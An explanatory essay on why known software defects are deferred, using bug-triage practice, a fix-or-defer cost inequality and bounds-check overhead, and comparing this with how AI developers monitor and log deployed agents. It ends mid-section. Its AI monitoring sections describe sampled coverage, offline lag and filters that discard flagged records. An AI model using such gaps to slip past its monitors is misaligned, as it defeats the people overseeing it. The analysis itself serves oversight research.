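# Why known safety bugs go unfixed in shipped software, and whether AI developers defer monitoring and logging for the same reasons

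## What known defects, monitoring and logging are

A known defect is a fault in a product that its maker has recorded and could work on. Software companies routinely sell products with known defects. Pogue, in *Why We’re All Beta Testers Now* (2014), recalls telling a business-school class never to use customers as testers. Students who had spent their summers at software companies replied that every software product ships with known bugs: the company fixes the big ones, releases the product to start bringing in revenue, and leaves the rest for later. Deferral means leaving a known defect for later, whether by explicit decision or because nobody makes one.

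AI developers make similar choices about monitoring and logging. Monitoring means having a program read what an AI system receives, writes and does, and flag trouble. Logging means keeping records of that activity. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gathers the obstacles that practitioners named in the literature and at three workshops that the US standards institute NIST ran in 2025. They included money, computing power and staff, as well as competitive pressure, worries about privacy and security, and the lack of trusted methods. Limited resources are therefore one of several possible explanations for gaps in AI monitoring, and weighing them against the others requires care about what a missing monitor has in common with an unfixed bug.

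### The life of a bug report

Suppose a browser sometimes discards a half-written form when a laptop wakes from sleep, and a user reports it. The report goes into a bug tracker, a database that keeps a page, status and history for each fault. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and WebKit, the open-source engine inside Apple's Safari, both use a tracker called Bugzilla, where a new report can have the status UNCONFIRMED.

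WebKit's *Bug Life Cycle* describes what happens next. Someone with the right to confirm bugs checks whether the report contains enough information to act on. The process may end there if another user already reported the fault, the fault no longer appears in the latest code, or the behavior is not a fault. Otherwise the status becomes NEW, and then ASSIGNED once an engineer accepts the problem as real. The engineer attaches a patch, a proposed change to the code. A reviewer may send it back because the correction is wrong or the tests are too thin. After approval, a programmer with the necessary rights adds the patch to the shared code and marks the bug FIXED. Typically, the original reporter then builds the new version and checks that the form survives; if it does not, the bug is reopened. WebKit closes the report only after a version with the fix has reached the public. Even a one-line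 correction can therefore take up several people's time.

A bug report can also stall. Triage is the sorting of reports by urgency, and Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla* requires triagers to rate the severity of every defect, meaning how much damage it does, from S1 (the worst) to S4. Mozilla's *Defect Severity* lists crashes with data loss as an example of S1. A bug is S2 if it is bad or frequent enough that a Firefox user could reasonably switch browsers over it. Priority is a separate scale for timing. The team means to reach P1 and P2 bugs soon, P3 bugs go in the backlog of recorded bugs that nobody has yet dealt with, and the team will leave P5 bugs alone unless an outsider supplies a patch.

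Under one of Mozilla's rules, a bug can be deferred without anyone deciding to defer it. If a minor defect with backlog priority was present in one version of Firefox and is still open, Mozilla treats it as "wontfix" for the next version, and this repeats with each release. A team may also close such a bug for good with the resolution WONTFIX, which in Mozilla's *Bug Statuses* means a real bug that nobody will ever fix. These choices rest on the fix-or-defer inequality, which compares the loss a fix would spare the vendor with the total cost of the fix. Microsoft's *Eric Sink*, a blog post on the founder of the software firm SourceGear, gives the inequality's terms as severity, frequency, cost and risk.

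Maintainers on GitHub, the large host for open-source code, use the "wontfix" label more loosely than Mozilla does. Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025), in *Deciphering WONTFIX*, examined 3,132 of GitHub's most popular projects and found that about 30% had applied the label. They then read a random sample of 400 labeled reports from 44,376. In 14%, a satisfactory workaround already existed. Another 11% were infeasible, too difficult, or likely to add more complexity than they were worth, and 9% interested nobody. The largest group, 25%, drew no useful discussion. *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (2019), an earlier study of 667 such reports, found that only 4.9% were impossible or too expensive to fix, while more than half were requests for features that the project did not need or already had. Neither study measures how often vendors leave real defects alone because of cost. Volunteers maintain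 many of these projects, much of what they refuse was never a defect, and bugs that stay open in a backlog never get the label.

A mitigation is a change that makes a defect harder to trigger or less harmful without removing it. If a browser saved a draft of the form every thirty seconds, the fault would remain, but the user would lose less. A workaround leaves the code as it is and relies on the user to act, for example by copying the text before closing the lid. Any change, including a mitigation, can also introduce a new fault, called a regression, so an engineer may leave a small bug alone to avoid causing a larger one. Mozilla reviews undecided regressions at a weekly meeting, and its triage guide warns that reworking fragile code can be risky.

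### One request through an AI system

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI model that can run commands as well as write text, to delete old test files from a company's storage. The model receives the engineer's request, preceded by any standing instructions from the company. It converts this text into large arrays of numbers and computes from them, often writing out some reasoning before it produces an answer or an action, in this case a delete command. The software around the model, known as a scaffold, runs the command and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop may repeat hundreds of times in a single task. The scaffold also stores a record of each step if the developer has set it up to do so.

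A monitor can attach at any of these points. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, can read the input. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that the company's generally released models ship with such classifiers. A probe, a much smaller classifier, can read the internal numbers the model has already computed. Another AI model can read the reasoning or the delete command as it appears, or later from the stored record.

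A log is a stored record that people can go back to. It doesn't flag anything by itself. Anthropic states in its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview that it logs everything the model does during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and most of what it does in evaluations, so that staff can investigate afterwards. Logs help with this only if they are complete and nobody has tampered with them.

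An incident alert belongs to the last stage of monitoring, when a flag has to reach someone who can act. Anthropic's report describes the intermediate stages fairly fully. One monitor reads what the model writes for most internal users, covering all traffic from the most common agent scaffolds and samples of the rest. A second monitor also reads the prompts, for a 25% sample of the steps in which those agents take actions. Other programs filter out common kinds of false alarm, which removes 95% of the second monitor's flags, and summarize what is left. Researchers then read around 50 complete records a week and escalate the worrying ones. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) assumes much the same sequence for a generic AI laboratory reconstructed from public documents, with people examining a minority of cases in depth.

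The arrangement resembles bug triage. There are more flags than people can read, so something has to sort them, and the sorting can go wrong. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that a later filter can discard a record that the monitor correctly flagged. The developer may then never learn of the incident, even though the monitor worked.

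### Blocking and offline monitoring

Whether a monitor can stop the delete command depends on when the monitor reads it. Under blocking monitoring, the software holds the command until the monitor approves it, so a correct flag saves the files. However, this delays every action, and a mistaken flag interrupts legitimate work. Under offline monitoring, the command runs immediately and the monitor reads the record afterwards, which avoids the delay but cannot prevent the deletion.

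*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reserves the word "monitor" for programs that only observe, and calls a program that can block actions a "governance boundary". More common usage calls both monitors, but observation alone still cannot prevent the harm it observes. Anthropic argues that offline monitoring is useful because people can undo the consequences of many bad actions, and catching one can help to prevent others. A flag an hour later may be good enough if the company has a backup of the affected files, but probably not if the agent has sent a password to a stranger.

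Monitoring delays therefore matter a great deal. Carlucci and colleagues single out a 30-minute lag to compare with how fast agents act, and an agent can do a lot in half an hour. GovAI asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. Some safeguards avoid this delay by blocking actions without any AI monitor. In the generic laboratory that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a person must usually approve any command outside a preapproved list, and at least some agents run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach.

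Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that a monitor reads. Developers often leave it partial to save money. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, explain that running the most capable monitors on all traffic is very costly, so developers tend to use cheap monitors widely and keep the strong ones for riskier activity. Gaps can then arise because some traffic is exempt, the sorting rules send dangerous activity to a weak monitor, or the records are incomplete.

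A coverage figure also needs a denominator. If a monitor reads a random 25% of an agent's steps and a task has ten steps, the chance that it reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Since the prompt for a late step normally contains the earlier ones, that one reading may cover most of the task, so sampling a quarter of the steps can cover most of the activity. But small gaps add up over many actions. *The Two Boundaries* puts the chance of at least one ungoverned effect at 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. These figures match a 1% chance of missing each action, if misses are independent. Real misses often aren't independent. A monitor that skips one category of traffic misses everything in that category, however high its overall coverage, so it matters more which activity the monitor misses than how much.

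### When a missing monitor is a defect

A bug fix removes a known source of harm. A monitor or log makes harm visible, but prevents it only if a person or a blocking mechanism acts on what it shows. For example, fixing an agent that deletes the wrong files would stop the deletions, while a log would show which files were deleted. A missing monitor is first of all a missing feature, and may not be a defect.

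Bug trackers separate defects from feature requests. In *Clear definition of defect vs. enhancement vs. task in Firefox-related components*, posted on Mozilla's tracker, the contributor emceeaich proposed counting regressions, crashes and security issues as defects and new features as enhancements. Under Mozilla's triage rules, a feature request gets no severity rating and drops out of later triage queries, and product managers normally review it instead. If an AI developer had similar rules, a request for a monitor could stay open for years without anyone having to rate the harm of not having it.

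A missing monitor becomes a known defect in any of three circumstances. The first is that the developer promised it, to customers or in a published safety framework. Outsiders can check such a promise only against what the developer discloses, and a vague promise gives them even less to check. Where the public documents name nobody responsible for a control, Carlucci and colleagues record that nobody is named and do not infer that the control is missing inside the company.

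The developer may also rely on the monitor in a safety argument, a reasoned case that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's risk report, for example, counts offline monitoring as a significant layer of defense against threats the company could recover from, while acknowledging that the monitoring does not cover all use. Any gap in such a monitor weakens the argument, so the developer has a reason to care about the gap even if no customer asks about it.

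Finally, an employee or outside tester may have shown the developer that the monitor does not work. This demonstration is like a user's bug report, and from that date the developer has a fault on record that it could work on.

### Known, unknown and deliberate gaps

Monitoring can be missing or fail for different reasons, and the records can help distinguish them. Sometimes the developer knew of the gap and deferred the work, in which case the evidence would be a record older than the failure, such as a tracker entry or a tester's report. In other cases, a setting was wrong or a new kind of traffic bypassed older rules, and nobody knew, so the earliest record of the gap dates from its discovery. Sometimes a safeguard worked and someone switched it off on purpose. A developer may want to measure what a model can do without it, or may have agreed with a customer not to keep records, and there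 should then be a configuration or contract with a reason for the choice.

Overhead, meaning all the money, work, computing and delay a safeguard involves, explains some of these situations better than others. It can directly explain a deferral, since somebody could have weighed the overhead of closing the gap against the benefit. Nobody could have done so for a gap nobody knew about, although a company that saved money on testing its monitors may have made such gaps more likely. A developer who switched a safeguard off might have done so to avoid extra computing or delay on every use, but might just as easily have done so for privacy or the needs of an experiment.

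Once a tester reports an unknown gap, each further release without a repair is a deferral. A gap can also become less deliberate over time. A safeguard that someone disabled for a one-week test may stay off for a year because everyone forgot about it, and by then it is hard to call the gap deliberate. An engineer may also know about a gap that the managers who approve a launch have never heard of. Mozilla's triage guide addresses a similar problem by requiring staff who find a severe bug filed under the wrong component to notify the release managers, so that nobody loses track of it. For outsiders, the dates on the records are usually the best evidence of who knew what, but companies do not always publish them.

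## How a software team decides whether to fix a known bug

A team that has confirmed a bug and recorded it in its tracker still has to decide whether to fix it. Two founders of small software companies have described how they make this decision, and the fix-or-defer inequality follows almost directly from their advice.

### Sink's four questions and Spolsky's rule

In *My life as a Code Economist*, Sink (2005) asks four questions about every bug: how severe its effect is, how often it happens, how much effort a fix would take, and what the fix might break. Severity and frequency determine whether the bug deserves attention at all. The effort and risk of a fix can only lower the bug's priority, so a team shouldn't change unimportant code just because the change is easy.

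Sink's company, SourceGear, had just misjudged the risk of a fix. It sold Vault, a program that stores successive versions of a customer's source code. Bug 10016 made Vault unusable for some customers on Linux and Mac computers, who were a small part of the customer base. The fix looked small and safe, and SourceGear released it on October 31, 2005, but it stopped customers from retrieving some of their files. Another change in the same release lost users' settings. SourceGear put out three releases in five days, and in the last one it removed the fix, which left bug 10016 open again. With a better estimate of the risk, the company might have deferred the fix, since so few customers had the original problem.

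Vault also had a very slow command for permanently erasing files. Customers complained about it, but a rewrite would have taken one developer about a month. The command was also the only one in the product that destroyed data, so the developers were afraid to change it and found other things to do. SourceGear eventually scheduled the rewrite for version 4.0.

Joel Spolsky, a co-founder of Fog Creek Software, states a similar rule in terms of money. He argues in *Hard-assed Bug Fixin'*, a 2001 post on his blog Joel on Software, that a fix matters only when it is worth more than it costs. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 sandwiches a day at a profit of 15 cents each and could sell twice as many. New software would double its output but crush about one sandwich an hour. Fixing the bug first would take three days, saving 72 sandwiches but forgoing $45,000 in profit. The delay would be worthwhile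 only if each crushed sandwich cost more than $625.

Most bugs aren't like this, and Spolsky thinks most of the bugs people fix are worth fixing. Fog Creek decided to fix all of the roughly 30 known bugs in its own product, which it expected to take 20 person-days, or $48,000 at its consulting rates. Spolsky expected support calls to fall from an hour a day to 15 minutes, saving about $150,000 over time. He also wanted to include the sales lost when customers saw the demo crash, but could only estimate them at between $7,000 and $100,000.

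A fix can pass this test and still not be the best use of the team's time. Spolsky would leave a crash that affects one user of an obscure operating system if the same time could go to a feature that sells 20,000 copies to a large customer. The team therefore has to weigh a fix against the value of the other work it could do in that time, which may be much more than the engineers' wages.

### The inequality with numbers

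Sink's questions and Spolsky's rule fit into one comparison. A vendor that considers only its own money should fix a bug when

s·N·q·L·T > E + N·k·T + b·B

On the left side, N users each encounter the bug q times a year and lose L each time, over the product's remaining T years. The vendor bears only a share s of that loss, through support calls, refunds and departing customers. The right side contains the engineering cost E, the running cost k per user per year, and the probability b of a regression times its cost B. Sink's severity corresponds to L, his frequency to q and N, his cost to E, and his risk to b·B. He doesn't ask about running cost, which is negligible for most fixes but decisive for some.

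Take the browser bug that discards half-written forms, with invented figures:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Users | 200,000 |
| q | Failures per user per year | 0.5 |
| L | Loss per failure | $2 |
| T | Remaining years | 3 |
| s | Vendor's share of the loss | 5% |
| E | Engineering cost | $20,000 |
| k | Running cost per user per year | $0.01 |
| b | Chance of a regression | 15% |
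| B | Vendor's cost if there is a regression | $60,000 |

Without a fix, users lose 200,000 × 0.5 × $2 × 3 = $600,000, and the vendor bears 5% of that, or $30,000. The fix would cost the vendor $20,000 in engineering, 200,000 × $0.01 × 3 = $6,000 in running costs, and 15% of $60,000, or $9,000, in expected regressions. The total of $35,000 is more than the vendor would lose by leaving the bug in place, so it defers the fix.

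Setting s to 1 counts everyone's losses and so shows whether the fix is worthwhile for society as a whole, provided that B also includes what a regression would cost users. If the vendor bears 5% of the losses from a regression too, the full cost of a regression is $1.2 million, and 15% of that is $180,000. The total cost of the fix rises to $206,000, but this is about a third of the $600,000 it would save, so the fix is worthwhile for society.

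The answer also changes as the product grows. Dividing both sides by N gives the comparison for a single user:

s·q·L·T > E/N + k·T + b·B/N

The team pays for engineering once, so the cost per user falls from 10 cents with 200,000 users to 1 cent with 2 million. The running cost stays at 3 cents per user over the three years, however many users there are. The cost of a regression probably grows with the number of people it annoys, in which case it stays at 4.5 cents per user. The fix saves the vendor 15 cents per user, which leaves 7.5 cents after these two costs to pay for engineering, so the fix breaks even at about 267,000 users. But if the running cost were 4 cents a year instead of 1, the vendor would lose 1.5 cents per user even if the engineering were free, and its total loss would grow with the number of users.

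Sink doubts that such calculations can settle anything, and writes that an algorithm for ranking bugs automatically doesn't exist and never will. The example partly supports him. If the vendor's share were 10% instead of 5%, the fix would save it $60,000 and the decision would flip, and few companies know their share that precisely. The inequality is more useful for seeing which term a decision depends on.

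The programmer Jeff Atwood, in Coding Horror's *Not All Bugs Are Worth Fixing*, estimates that everyone agrees on only 10–20% of the bugs that testers find. People argue about the rest because testers aren't users, and nobody knows whether a real user would ever run into those bugs. He would give a customer's report ten times the weight of a tester's, and wants teams to base triage on crash reports and other data from actual use. The decision also depends on whether the people who can fix a bug pay for the support calls it causes. Spolsky recalls that in the early 1990s Microsoft began charging each product unit for its customers' support calls, which the company had previously paid for without billing the units. The units started asking for lists of the top ten bugs, and support costs fell sharply once they worked on those.

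### Shipping now and fixing later

A vendor can also release a product with a known bug and fix it later, which is sometimes better than fixing it before release or never fixing it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of this choice. Sending a patch to one more customer costs almost nothing, so a patch for a million customers costs about the same as one for a thousand. A vendor therefore has a reason to start selling early, with more bugs, and to patch once the market is larger. The more it invests in its ability to patch, the earlier it can release.

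Suppose fixing the form bug before launch would delay the browser by a month and cost the vendor $50,000 in profit. If the vendor instead launches on time and patches the bug after six months, with an average of 50,000 users in the meantime, those users lose 50,000 × 0.5 × $2 × 0.5 = $25,000. The vendor bears $1,250 of that loss, so waiting is much cheaper for it than delaying the launch. Waiting can also be better for the vendor than never fixing the bug. If the browser has 500,000 users after those six months and two and a half years left, the fix saves the vendor $62,500 and costs it $55,000.

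Waiting also gives the team more information. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models a vendor whose users report errors after release. These reports make bugs cheaper to find, and an early release brings in revenue for longer, but users who encounter bugs think less of the vendor. In the model, this loss of goodwill is proportional to the number of users and the number of remaining bugs, so a bug does less damage in the first months, when few people have the product, than it would later. The vendor fixes known bugs at a constant rate per bug. If that rate is one per year, about 5% of any given list of known bugs remains after three years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), and some are still unfixed when the product is retired.

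Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, even though it bears only part of the harm from those bugs. The result also appears in the version of *Sell First, Fix Later* that *Management Science* published in 2006. A plausible explanation is that users benefit from having a product sooner, and the seller can't charge them for all of that benefit. If 10,000 people would have used the browser during the month of delay, and each would have gained $3 from it, the delay costs them $30,000. This is more than the $25,000 that users lose to the bug before the patch arrives.

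A known bug at launch is therefore weak evidence that a vendor is neglecting its users. A patch that never comes is much stronger evidence, because the case for early release assumes that the vendor will patch the bug later. The result is purely theoretical and applies to a monopolist. When Arora and colleagues added a competitor to the model, the firm offering customers more value released its product earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but more investment in patches.

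Sink makes the competitive argument less formally, saying that a company that spends an extra year on quality gives its rivals a year of sales. He also describes an opposite case, in which he worked on mobile phone software that the manufacturer burned permanently into a chip. Nobody could patch a phone after it shipped, so the team spent most of its time testing and fixing bugs before release.

### Rare bugs and faulty fixes

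How often a bug occurs can matter more than anything else in the inequality. In IBM's research journal in 1984, Adams modeled each defect as causing problems at random, at its own average rate, as the software ran. Most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance came from a fairly small number that caused problems often, and these tended to be found early in the product's life. Once the code had hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to wait for a problem and then get the fix than to install fixes for problems other customers had met, since the fixes could contain errors of their own.

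In the browser example, a bug that each user meets once in a thousand years would cost the 200,000 users a total of only $1,200 over three years, which would justify very little engineering. But if each failure destroyed $10,000 worth of data, the total would be $6 million, so rarity isn't enough to dismiss a bug. Rarity is an especially poor guide for security flaws, because a flaw that no customer has met in ten years may start causing harm every day once criminals learn to trigger it on purpose.

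Faulty fixes are common enough to affect the decision. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined samples of post-release fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were wrong most often, at 39%.

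The 15% in the browser example is at the low end of this range. Raising it to 39%, with everything else unchanged, moves the break-even point from about 267,000 users to nearly 6.7 million. This probably overstates the danger, since not every incorrect fix is a regression. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It counts a fix as incomplete if it misses part of the original defect, repairs it improperly or introduces a new one. A fix that misses part of the defect wastes engineering time but may leave users no worse off.

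Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. That figure alone doesn't show that newcomers are more likely to get a fix wrong, because they also make some of the correct ones. But the researchers concluded that the people who wrote and reviewed bad fixes usually didn't know the code well enough. If so, the risk of a fix depends on who is available to make it as well as on the bug.

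The people involved also affect which bugs get fixed. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues analyzed bug records from Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Developers were more likely to fix a bug if the person who reported it had a good reputation, or if the people handling it were on the same team and worked near each other. Some of this fits the inequality, since nearby teammates can sort out a problem with less effort, and respected reporters may pick more serious bugs. But it also suggests that of two equally harmful bugs, one can be fixed and the other left for reasons unrelated to users.

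Bugs also seem to take longer to fix when another organization maintains the code. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora package software that other, "upstream" projects write and maintain. *Upstream bug management in Linux distributions* (2022) covers high-severity bugs in such packages. In Debian, 13.9% of the bug records explicitly credited the fix to the upstream project and 13.3% to the distribution, while the rest didn't make clear who had fixed the bug, if anyone had. Where the records were clear, users waited longer for upstream fixes. But those records are a small part of the total, and distributions may fix the easier bugs themselves, which could explain the difference.

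*Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) gives more recent figures on fix times. Its publisher, Qodo, sells code-review tools and so has an interest in the subject. Developers fixed 29% of the bugs within a week, and many of these were simple slips, such as a wrong default value or a missing check. The bugs that lasted for months included concurrency faults and bugs triggered by rare combinations of settings. The inequality would predict this, since such bugs are infrequent and risky to fix. However, a bug that appears only under unusual conditions may last for months because nobody has noticed it, not because anyone decided to defer the fix.

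### When a team runs out of hours

The inequality treats each bug separately, but a team has limited hours for all its repairs. If the worthwhile fixes would take 600 hours this month and the team has 400, it must leave 200 hours of them undone. It does best to start with the fixes that bring the largest net benefit per hour, so a bug that is worth fixing may still go unfixed because other fixes bring more. This problem never arises in August and Niculescu's model, because the vendor makes more fixes per month when the list is longer. Few real teams can do that, least of all volunteers who maintain software in their evenings.

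AI made this limit much more visible in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use its Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers. According to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the difficulty had already shifted from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, though many of those reports were recent.

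The gap then widened. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to company figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, the company's dashboard showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). In about five months, Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every new patch, and the number of reports without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

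The security firm VulnCheck gives a bleaker account. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the ledger listed another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Between early September and early November, Anthropic announced nearly 12,000 more findings and marked only 15 more as fixed.

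The figure of 15 is misleading, however. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that only 217 of the 629 patched flaws are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's total includes any patch that lands after a report, even if the maintainer never replied. An earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gave the dashboard's September count as 421. Maintainers therefore produced about 208 patches in those two months, rather than 15, which is still far too few to clear the backlog.

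Measuring the maintainers against all 37,966 findings would also be unfair, because Anthropic had reported only about one in seven of them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how much it can report.

Anthropic tried to shorten the queue for checking by sending some reports unreviewed to maintainers who had agreed to this, which moved the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing, according to Poireault. Curl has published 34 of them, and VulnCheck counts 19 that weren't vulnerabilities, six of low severity and nine still waiting for a decision. Among the reports with a decision, curl's volunteers had to read about four to find each real vulnerability, before they could estimate any of the terms in the inequality.

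The reports' severity ratings did not help much in choosing what to read first. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Anthropic's Claude model and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. KIberblick notes that since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because of the number of reports.

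Maintainers might defer some of the backlog even if they had plenty of time. VulnCheck identified 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic was credited with finding, and knew of attacks using only two. A maintainer with other work to do might reasonably leave a minor flaw that nobody is exploiting. But attackers have had little time to study most of these flaws, and they can't easily exploit the ones that are still secret, so the low count is weak evidence of what will happen to software that stays unpatched.

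Organizations with paid staff have fixed flaws faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox version while testing Mythos. Companies using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells for finding and patching flaws, fixed more than 2,100 in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

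## Fixes that slow the software down

Some fixes slow the product down every time somebody uses it, even if a well-staffed team wrote and tested them. This slowdown is the running cost in the fix-or-defer inequality. Examples include protections against memory errors and against flaws in processors. Researchers have measured how much many of these protections slow software down, so the history of these protections can show whether vendors adopt a safety measure once the slowdown becomes small.

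### Memory errors and bounds checks

Programs written in C and C++ manage the computer's memory directly. Suppose a program keeps a list of ten numbers, in positions 0 to 9, and a mistake makes it write to position 12. The program writes to the place in memory where position 12 would be, even though that memory holds something else, perhaps a variable recording whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who controls the position and the value could then gain an administrator's powers. This is a spatial error, in which a program reaches outside the memory it was meant to use. In a temporal error, a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using the old address after other data has moved in.

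A bounds check stops spatial errors. Before each access, the program compares the position with the length of the list. If the position is 12 and the length is 10, the program halts instead of touching the memory. Java, Python, Go and Rust do this by default, but C++ traditionally hasn't. According to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), spatial errors account for 40% of the memory-safety flaws that attackers are known to have exploited over about a decade.

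In *Memory Safe C/C++*, the computer scientist John Regehr lists possible reasons why programmers left such protections off for so long. The slowdown may do more harm than the attacks, or it may only seem to because people feel it immediately and the attacks come later. The tools may also crash or raise false alarms, or programmers may leave them off out of inertia. Only in the first case are programmers correctly weighing the slowdown against the attacks.

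### The 10% threshold

In *SoK* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues compared the protections researchers had proposed with those vendors had adopted. They found that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tended not to be widely adopted, and noted that some people put the limit at 5%. The table lists some of these techniques and their slowdowns on standard benchmark programs.

| Technique | What it does | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use in 2013 |
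|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | Refuses to run data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | Detect some overwritten return addresses | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomization, libraries only | Hides where shared code sits in memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% | 12% | No |
| Address randomization, whole program (32-bit) | Hides the main program's code too | 10% | 26% | No |
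| Write Integrity Testing | Limits which data each instruction can overwrite | 10% | 25% | No |
| SoftBound | Checks the bounds of every pointer | 67% | 150% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | Also stops temporal errors | 116% | 300% | No |

Every technique in wide use had an average overhead of about zero, so the table is as consistent with a threshold of 1% as with one of 10%. The slowdowns are also rough estimates, because the tools' own developers measured them on different computers and sometimes with different programs.

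Compatibility was another obstacle. Many of the slow techniques failed to work with older, unmodified libraries and could raise false alarms when a protected program used one. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overhead of Write Integrity Testing low and blamed these compatibility problems for its absence from real products.

Address randomization gives better evidence that speed matters, because most Linux distributions adopted only the part that did not slow programs down. They randomized the position of libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, even though attackers could use it, because moving the program would have slowed 32-bit machines by 10% on average.

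The overhead a vendor can afford depends on its losses and its computing bill, so we shouldn't expect one threshold for all software. If we ignore the cost of engineering and regressions, a protection pays for itself when s·q·L, the vendor's yearly loss per user, is greater than k, the yearly running cost per user. Suppose the vendor spends c on computing per user per year and the protection raises that bill by a fraction o. Then k = o·c, and the break-even overhead is s·q·L/c. If memory errors cost the vendor 20 cents per user per year and computing costs it $4, it can afford an overhead of 5%, provided that the protection stops all the errors. With a computing bill of $40, it can afford only 0.5%. The 10% figure therefore describes what vendors had accepted by 2013 and doesn't determine what a particular vendor should accept.

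### Google's 0.3%

Kinuko Yasuda of Google recalls in *Safety at Scale* (2025) that the company's engineers also used to think bounds checks would slow live services too much. The checks turned out to slow those services by 0.30% on average. A company with 100,000 fully busy machines would need about 300 more to make up for that, compared with 67,000 more for SoftBound.

The checks are in libc++, a version of the C++ standard library, which supplies the lists, strings and other containers that most C++ programs use. Its hardened mode checks every access to a list and makes sure a container isn't empty before the program reads from it. Google first used the mode in its Chrome browser in 2022, and by November 2024 had made it the default on its servers, including those for Search, Gmail and YouTube.

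Several things kept the slowdown small. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can remove a check when it can prove that the check will always pass, as in a loop that runs from the first entry of a list to the last. According to Yasuda, other languages that check bounds by default drove improvements to LLVM, the compiler project that Google uses. Apple's engineers had written an efficient hardened mode, and Google reduced the slowdown further by giving the compiler records of which code runs most often. Google also found one unnecessary check, and removing it cut the slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%. Where speed mattered most, programmers could still use unchecked accesses after a careful review, and a very small number of components did not use the hardened mode at all.

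Much of the drop in slowdown from 67% to 0.3% came from checking less, not from making the same protection faster. SoftBound checks every pointer in a program, while the hardened library checks only accesses that go through its own containers, so a program that uses a bare memory address remains exposed. The benchmarks also differ. Szekeres and colleagues used figures from programs that keep the processor busy all the time, while Google averaged over services that also wait for disks and networks.

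Varlamov and Dionne (2024), two Apple engineers who worked on the hardened library, defend this choice. In their experience, a small set of checks that many people use is far more valuable than a thorough set that few turn on. Checks for out-of-bounds access to containers are among the most valuable, and they slow the software down fairly little.

At Google, the checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over ten years old. After engineers fixed them, segmentation faults (crashes that occur when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to) fell by 30% across Google's servers. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own staff attacked its systems. Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. If its servers cost $1 billion a year to run (an invented figure), a 0.3% slowdown would cost $3 million a year. That is $1,500 to $3,000 for each bug prevented,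 roughly what Fog Creek charged for a day of a programmer's time in 2001.

Besides the slowdown, Google had to deal with new crashes, because a bounds check turns a rare, unpredictable error into a crash that happens every time. Yasuda names both as objections the team had to answer. In the inequality, the new crashes count as part of the risk of a regression. Google started in late 2022 with development builds, moved on to tests and preproduction systems, and then to a few live services, fixing bugs at each stage before going further. The whole process took about two years, even though the checks themselves slowed the software very little.

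Temporal errors remain a harder problem. Yasuda reports that stopping them at run time slows software down much less than it used to, but still several times as much as bounds checking does. Google has instead improved the warnings programmers get when they compile code, which don't slow down the finished software. Google estimates that these warnings would have prevented about 17% of the use-after-free errors, a common type of temporal error, that it detected in live services.

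### Apple moves the cost into the chip

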